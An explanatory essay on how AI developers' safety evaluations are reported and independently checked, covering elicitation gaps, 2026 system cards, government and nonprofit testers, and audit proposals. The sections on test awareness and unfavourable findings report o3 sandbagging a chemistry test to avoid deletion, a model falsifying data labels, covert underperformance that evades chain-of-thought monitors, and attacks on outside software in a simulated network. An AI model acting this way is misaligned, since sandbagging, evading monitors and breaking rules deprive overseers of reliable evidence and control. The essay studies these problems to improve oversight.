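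Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse, because criminals can't use an ability they can't draw out of the model. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at drawing out abilities. They can get an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the model. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

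Some developers allow for error by setting low alert thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes thresholds well below the level at which the company thinks a model could do severe harm. Let D be the dangerous score, T the alert threshold, g the amount by which testing understates the model, and r the model's improvement before the next test. A score below T is reassuring only if g + r is less than D − T, and nobody knows g. If D is 70 and T is 50, testing that understates the model by 15 points leaves room for less than 5 points of improvement.

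### Better elicitation or a different scoring rule

One pair of tests gives an idea of how large g can be. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, gave models a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, where a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The Meta researchers concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

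Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let the same model reason at length, browse the code, run its own programs and use a debugger. It scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 counting the best of ten attempts. Extra attempts helped little without the tools, and the model scored only 0.20 with 20 attempts under Meta's rules. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 with the tools and 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

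In the researchers' second result, on tests that required the model to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but a better crash detector alone had doubled it to 0.32. The researchers then noticed that many of the programs had an easy crash that the test's designers had not intended. With that crash removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 0.55.

The model was OpenAI's, so Meta was not understating its own product. The low score probably came more from a crude method than from a motive to report a low number. Glazunov and Brand also thought models still needed substantial progress before they could matter in security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right in 2024, even though the score of 0.05 was not evidence for it.

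Google DeepMind's score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person several hours, changed for a different reason. The company first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution. In May 2025 it changed the figure to 0.73, explaining that it had recalculated the result using METR's methodology. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, 2025) compares people and models by the best of several attempts. Neither the model nor its tools had improved. Google DeepMind kept its conclusion that the model was far from matching experts, and still put its performance at roughly 10 to 30 percent of theirs. If 0.73 were 30 percent of the experts' score, the experts would have scored about 2.4, so the company probably forgot to update the percentages.

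In a third case, which remains unexplained, Anthropic reported 0.21 on part of RE-Bench for a model widely known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, although METR had already obtained 0.51. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Weak elicitation could have caused the gap, but a difference in scoring could explain all of it, since a change of scoring rule raised Google DeepMind's score nearly fivefold.

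| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.05 | 0.71 | Reasoning and tools |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, with tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | Ten attempts instead of one |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, RE-Bench | About 0.15 | 0.73 | Scoring rule |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet, part of RE-Bench | 0.21 | 0.51 | Unknown |

Whether a safety test should count the best of several attempts depends on the harm. If a model succeeds with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance over ten attempts. A hacker can see at once which attempt worked and loses little from the failed ones. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might spend weeks on each attempt, so a single-attempt score better reflects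 that person's chance of success.

### What a reviewer found in 2025

*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a 2025 review, examined the latest safety results from five companies. The reviewer concluded that most of the reports did not support the companies' claims.

OpenAI said its models could not yet help novices create known biological threats but were close to being able to. Its model o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. A reviewer criticized OpenAI for not explaining why these results were reassuring or what result would have changed its conclusion.

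Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The reviewer objected to the RE-Bench gap, and also to Anthropic running one task only four times even though results varied widely between runs. The reviewer acknowledged not investigating how METR had scored its own tests, which matters a great deal for the gap.

Google DeepMind's model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new cybersecurity test. The company gave some context for this result by describing these challenges as being at the level of an experienced professional. The model also set off an alert, but the company did not publish the threshold for it. The reviewer expected the model to score higher with better tools. For biology and chemistry, the company reported six multiple-choice results without human scores for comparison.

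Meta acknowledged in a later version of its security tests that the lack of reasoning and tools was a limitation, but it used the same method again. It did not explain how it tested its newest models. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had done no dangerous-capability evaluations and had missed its own three-month deadline for updating its policy.

The reviewer called these examples "cherry-picked", so they do not show how common such faults were. They also describe reports from the first half of 2025, and at least one of the five companies has since changed what it publishes.

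### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses much of the complaint about biology. It gives the number of questions, the performance of human experts and a threshold for each of the four tests of whether the model could help a novice.

| Biology test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31 percent | 55.8 | 63.1 |
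| Faults in published protocols | 108 | 54 percent | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80 percent | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4 percent | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Because refusals lower Astra's raw score, OpenAI also counted them as correct answers to get an upper limit. On the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, this added 16 correct answers out of 60 and raised the score from well below the threshold to well above it. Scores were over the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated Astra as able to help novices and applied the matching safeguards.

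OpenAI was less sure how to decide whether Astra could help an expert design a new biological threat. It used four tests, three of them new, and set the thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called setting three of the thresholds "difficult". Astra scored below all four. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on a test about a virus that engineers use to deliver genes. Readers now know the rule and can dispute it, but they still have little evidence that the danger begins at 0.600.

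A score below the threshold can be very weak evidence of what a model can do, as one OpenAI test shows. Astra had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. The threshold was 30 percent, and both Astra and a version trained not to refuse scored zero. A model that named one protein at random should be right about 20 percent of the time, so the zero reflects how the model interpreted the question more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI then retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out from a variable's name that there was only one right answer.

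OpenAI seems to have tested Astra's cybersecurity abilities harder than its outside tester did. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 but did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, and left it to work without advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some protections. It broke into the official release 12 hours later. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, which would have been harder to conclude from Irregular's results.

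The card is weaker on whether Astra could speed up AI research. The model found the cause of 32 of 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, or 78 percent. OpenAI reports that this was below its threshold, but the text doesn't say what the threshold was. AI research is also the only category in which the company concluded the model needed no special safeguards.

Besides Irregular, OpenAI names four outside testers: AISI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the security company Gray Swan, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Google DeepMind has moved its results into a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue their own goals.

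Systematic comparisons of these reports are still rare, and the 2025 reviewer knew of almost no other analysis of companies' safety tests. METR has made a start by judging reports' main claims against fixed criteria, including whether a report gives enough information and whether its reasoning supports its conclusion. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. These reviews help readers assess individual reports but do not rank developers.

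### Models that recognise a test

Better thresholds and tools will not help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two effects. In a test of ability, a model may deliberately do badly, which is sandbagging by the model rather than the developer. In a test of behaviour, it may act more honestly or cautiously than it would in real use.

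O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note saying that OpenAI would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The experiment was artificial, so it doesn't show how often models do this unprompted, but it shows that a capable model can get a low score.

Testers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. This method is becoming less reliable. When AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. It mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent.

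Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, decided that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Its rate of misbehaviour when unaware is then the observed rate divided by the share of tests it does not recognise. If the observed rate is 0.17 percent and the model recognises half the tests, the rate when unaware is 0.34 percent, which is still low. If it recognises 99 percent of them, the rate is 17 percent. Whether the model rarely misbehaves when unaware therefore depends almost entirely on how often it recognises a test without saying so.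 Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the recorded one.

OpenAI tried to keep models from recognising that they were being tested by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than a staged test, although OpenAI could not exclude tasks on which a model recognised the test without showing it.

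A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra hard security challenges in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. It often considered that the network might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was sure of that, the test overstates what it would do in reality. AISI has not determined whether this was the case, and it notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules.

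Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure awareness of testing that the model had not expressed, and to suppress it by changing the model's internal workings. If that method proves reliable, testers could compare how a model behaves with and without this awareness.

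### Findings against the developer's interest

Developers have published many unfavourable results about their own models. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent when instructed to underperform. When they were also told to hide this, Astra evaded a monitor reading its chain of thought on more than 89 percent of the questions it deliberately got wrong, while the monitor caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", so every low score in the same system card is weaker evidence of the model's limits.

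OpenAI found monitoring even less effective in its own test of 50 programming tasks. When Astra was told to underperform and hide it, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected nothing. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the model's actions, caught only 2.1 percent of the cases. Sol did not underperform even when told to. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment does not show whether Astra is inclined to underperform on its own. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in a simulated AI company when it was not told to underperform.

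OpenAI reported the loss of monitoring even in its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for general readers. It also played down some favourable results. In one test, Astra's misconduct was easier to see from its actions than Sol's, and OpenAI explained that Astra had been worse at hiding it. OpenAI also warned that Astra's perfect score on a test of 41 known software flaws might reflect contamination.

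Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, and explained in its August 2026 risk report that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI both list corrections to their system cards. Anthropic corrected the model name on several charts two days after publishing its card for Fable 5, and OpenAI revised Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the tests incorrectly.

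These disclosures are good evidence that the companies do not publish only what makes them look safe, but weaker evidence that they have disclosed everything important, because an outsider cannot tell how many findings a company withheld. Some admissions also do a company little harm, since a warning about strong hacking skills can help sell the model to vetted customers. The finding that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance is more persuasive, because it casts doubt on OpenAI's own safety tests and does not make the model more attractive to customers.

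### How much secrecy the risk of misuse justifies

Developers say they cannot publish everything because some details would help people do harm. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, or explain how Astra did it, because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. OpenAI also withheld its detailed scenarios for biological attacks, but showed them to selected outside experts.

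Both decisions seem justified. A working attack on unpatched software is directly useful to a criminal, and a scenario that names a pathogen and the hardest steps could help someone plan an attack. But the reason for keeping software flaws secret no longer applies once users have installed the fixes. Publishing test questions could help an attacker and would also contaminate the test, so a developer has a good reason to keep them private for as long as it uses them.

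Publishing the number of questions, the threshold, the number of attempts, the margin of error or the result that would change the company's mind does not help anyone make a weapon, so the risk of misuse does not justify withholding them. OpenAI published most of them for its biology tests, which is good evidence that other developers could too. A company can also say that a model had a debugger and ten attempts without publishing the software that improved its hacking.

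The argument for withholding a model's test answers is generally weaker when the results are reassuring than when they are alarming. If a model really cannot help with a weapon, its failed answers contain little that an attacker could use. The answers become more hazardous as the model improves, but then the company can no longer cite the model's inability as evidence of safety.

Some of the missing evidence has nothing to do with weapons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used its models. The survey might help a competitor, which is an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, but Anthropic could protect itself by publishing the questions and overall results without the details of its research.

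## Who checks AI developers now, and what they can see

Most outside tests of unreleased AI models happen only with the developer's consent. US federal law does not require developers to let anyone test a model before release, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot demand access. The table compares the main checkers by who pays, who chooses them, what they can see, whether they can publish freely, and whether their results arrive before the model's release.

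| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Access | Publication without approval | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Government, $10 million a year | Government, if the developer agrees | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Has stopped publishing | Yes, by agreement |
| National Security Agency (US) | Government | Government, if the developer agrees | Models for up to 30 days | Uses classified tests | Yes, by agreement |
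| AISI (UK) | Government, about $80 million a year | Government, if the developer agrees | Unreleased models | Publishes some results | Often |
| METR | Donors | Developer invites it, or METR picks a public model | From public models to internal systems | Usually | Sometimes |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial contracts | Developer | Unreleased models, sometimes for only days | Results often appear in the developer's system card | Often |
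| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions | Epoch AI | Mostly what any customer can buy | Usually | Rarely |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Not specified | No date set |
| Professional auditors (proposed) | Several funders, including developers | Proposals differ | Internal records and models | Yes | Yes |

### Government testers

The American testing centre CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets the centre see abilities that refusals would hide. The centre already had agreements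 with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The public learns little from this access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

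Its independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. Former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, but others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

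A separate process covers hacking ability. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

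The White House finished the framework in August and showed it to developers but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The risk of misuse may justify classifying the test questions, but not hiding how the process works.

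The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Patriot Program Office had a similar double role when it scored its own missile, though the NSA does not build the models it judges.

A voluntary scheme also does not cover developers that decline to join. Still, the government can pressure companies in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions, for example, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

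AISI has more money than CAISI and a longer public record. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warns that it relies on developers' goodwill. This arrangement proved fragile in autumn 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI. It withdrew the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph.

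The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to want more power over developers. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would instead contribute its expertise to industry-wide standards. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could cut its budget or change its priorities.

### METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI

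METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs a developer's permission to see anything the public cannot. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, which no outside test could have answered. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, a condition that METR said did not apply to any other report on its website.

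Apollo Research also tests models before release, but it has commercial contracts as well as grants. Its findings often reach the public through the developer's system card, where the developer decides how much space to give them. Apollo was also limited by time when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It had three days, which was enough to run existing tests but probably not to design new ones to investigate odd results.

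Epoch AI mostly tests models after they go on sale, so it can choose which ones to test and publish what it finds. The secrecy over OpenAI's commission of FrontierMath was an exception. By the time Epoch publishes its results, customers may have been using the model for days or weeks.

A tester who buys access like any other customer may still be unable to repeat a published test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the published results they catalogued lacked at least one basic detail needed to do so. The tester also has to send its questions to the developer's computers. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a developer could log those questions and contaminate later tests, even by accident.

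### Auditors hired by the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

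The pledges are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline. The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they were allowed to see and what the companies refused to show them.

Proposals for a profession of AI auditors go further. Under one, auditors would examine a whole company, including its information security, its safety decisions and the models its staff use internally. They would grade each audit by how much assurance it gives, so that a quick review of documents could not be mistaken for a thorough inspection.

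Another proposal covers ordinary benchmark scores. A developer would give the auditor a model at least a week before launch. The auditor would run the tests in both a standard harness and the developer's preferred one, then publish both scores on launch day. Under this proposal, customers would have seen GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores side by side, with comparable figures for its rivals.

### What the EU, California and New York require

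The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

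Of the three sets of rules, the code has the strongest provisions on outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched early for an evaluator and found none. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including versions with few safeguards.

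California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put more weight on disclosure. Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of its risk assessments. SB 53 requires the summary to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

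| Rule | Report on a new model | Outside evaluation | Serious incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | To the EU's AI Office, usually before sale | Expected, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | To the public, at or before release | Developer must disclose how far it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
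| New York's RAISE Act | To the public, at or before release | Developer must disclose how far it used any | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, but the ban gives California's attorney general a reason to ask for the evidence behind a safety claim. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

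American AI law may soon change. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would set up federal oversight of the development and use of advanced AI, and its full name includes "Independent Evaluation".

### The Pentagon's test office

American weapons buyers had the same problem, and Congress dealt with part of it in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Members of both parties had lost confidence in the armed services' own tests of weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the secretary of defence rather than to the officials who buy weapons.

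The services still carry out the tests, but for major weapons the director must approve the test plan in writing. The law gives the director access to all the records and data the office considers necessary. It also bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in these tests, except in jobs they would do when the weapon is in service. A major programme cannot go into full production until the director has told the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director also reports to Congress every year.

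The office does not depend on the manufacturer for money, an invitation or permission to report, and it reports its findings before the largest orders are placed. No AI evaluator has this combination of powers.

The office's record is good but mixed. In 1997 the GAO studied 13 weapons programmes and concluded that the office had made tests more realistic and thorough. In November 2000 the director reported that the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was too unreliable for service. Weeks later one crashed, killing four marines. The Pentagon did not approve full production until 2005, after a redesign and new tests.

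The F-35 fighter shows how a programme can grow before the office's most important report is due. The Pentagon did not approve full production until March 2024, largely because a simulator needed for the final tests was years late. By then the manufacturer had built about 1,000 aircraft under the rules for early production. An unfavourable report at that stage could lead to repairs but was very unlikely to lead to cancellation. An AI developer that tests a model after thousands of its staff have come to rely on it would be in a similar position.

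The office is also less secure than its legal powers suggest. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication was likely, since each service has its own test agency, but those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons. Hegseth did not need to change the law to make the cuts, so the director kept the power to approve test plans but had about half as many people to read them.

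### Proofs that anyone can check

People can check some AI results with hardly any trust in the developer. To prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the author writes out the statement and every step in code. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the rules. Anyone can run the same check on their own computer, so it does not matter whether the author is a professor, a company or an AI model.

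On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent, or roughly 325, came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to check the remaining nearly 400 by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean, a proof-checking program, rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign.

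A checked proof guarantees only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the author declares both as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless author could therefore prove something true but useless. The author could also add the hardest part of the problem as an assumption. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, but someone still has to read the list and the definitions.

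The code also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, how much help the model had, or how many problems it tried. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9 percent. Even if every proof is correct, a mathematician with a new problem would still need that percentage to judge whether the model was likely to solve it.

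Most claims about AI can't be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Nobody can formally prove that a model gives good legal advice or would never help a terrorist, because nobody can state those properties precisely enough.

### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Anyone could check OpenAI's formal proofs in October, but outsiders could test the model that wrote them only with OpenAI's permission. Outsiders also need a company's permission to test any other model it keeps for its own staff.

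A test shortly before release may come too late for some risks. AISI wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". An internal model might write code for the company's own systems for months before an outside evaluator sees the model. OpenAI gave METR deep access for an October 2026 review of the company's internal monitoring, and METR found weaknesses that no test of a released model could have revealed.

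The law only partly covers AI models that developers use internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers do these assessments themselves, and the public does not see the summaries. The EU code requires a developer to submit its report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need a report.

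An auditor with early access may also test a different model from the one the developer releases. An auditor who had tested the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o3, for example, would have certified a model that no customer could buy. The auditor would need to confirm that the released model is the one it tested, or run the main tests again.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Audits cost money and take time. The Federation of American Scientists says federally funded research centres could do the work, because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and don't depend on developers for income. The expense is small for the largest companies, since AISI's whole annual budget is about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. A small developer would find an audit much harder to afford, which is a good reason to keep revenue thresholds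 like those in California and New York.

Delay is the more serious problem. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 three weeks after Fable 5, so a 30-day review of each model would have lasted longer than the gap between them. Auditors could reduce the delay by working inside the company all year and reserving long reviews for models much more capable than their predecessors. They would then have to decide what counts as "much more capable", and developers would have a reason to describe each release as a small step.

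Developers also worry about secrecy. An auditor with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is one more target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details in federal systems could attract attackers. Auditors can limit these risks by working on the developer's computers and taking away only their results.

Test questions also need protection. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what a test measures and the evidence that it works. The US standards institute NIST has long tested face-recognition software this way, using images the makers never see and publishing detailed reports on the results. This would not satisfy a company that wants to hide a bad score, but commercial embarrassment is a poor reason to keep safety information secret.

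Few people can audit AI developers, and the developers pay them much better than governments or charities do. If a law required audits before there were enough competent auditors, companies would buy cheap audits that found nothing. That is a strong argument for starting with the handful of largest developers, but a weaker one for waiting, since few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire one. The EU code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator is a sensible compromise, as long as the AI Office checks how hard they looked.

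Auditors may also come to depend on the companies they check. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. In 2002, Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. An AI law could do the same and have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. But few AI companies are large enough to need an audit, so even an assigned auditor would check the same companies repeatedly and might hope to work for them later.

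Public funding ends evaluators' dependence on developers but leaves them exposed to political pressure, as the cuts at the Pentagon's test office and the silence of CAISSI show. A law could better protect an AI test office by guaranteeing its budget for several years and requiring it to send its findings to the legislature and ministers at the same time.
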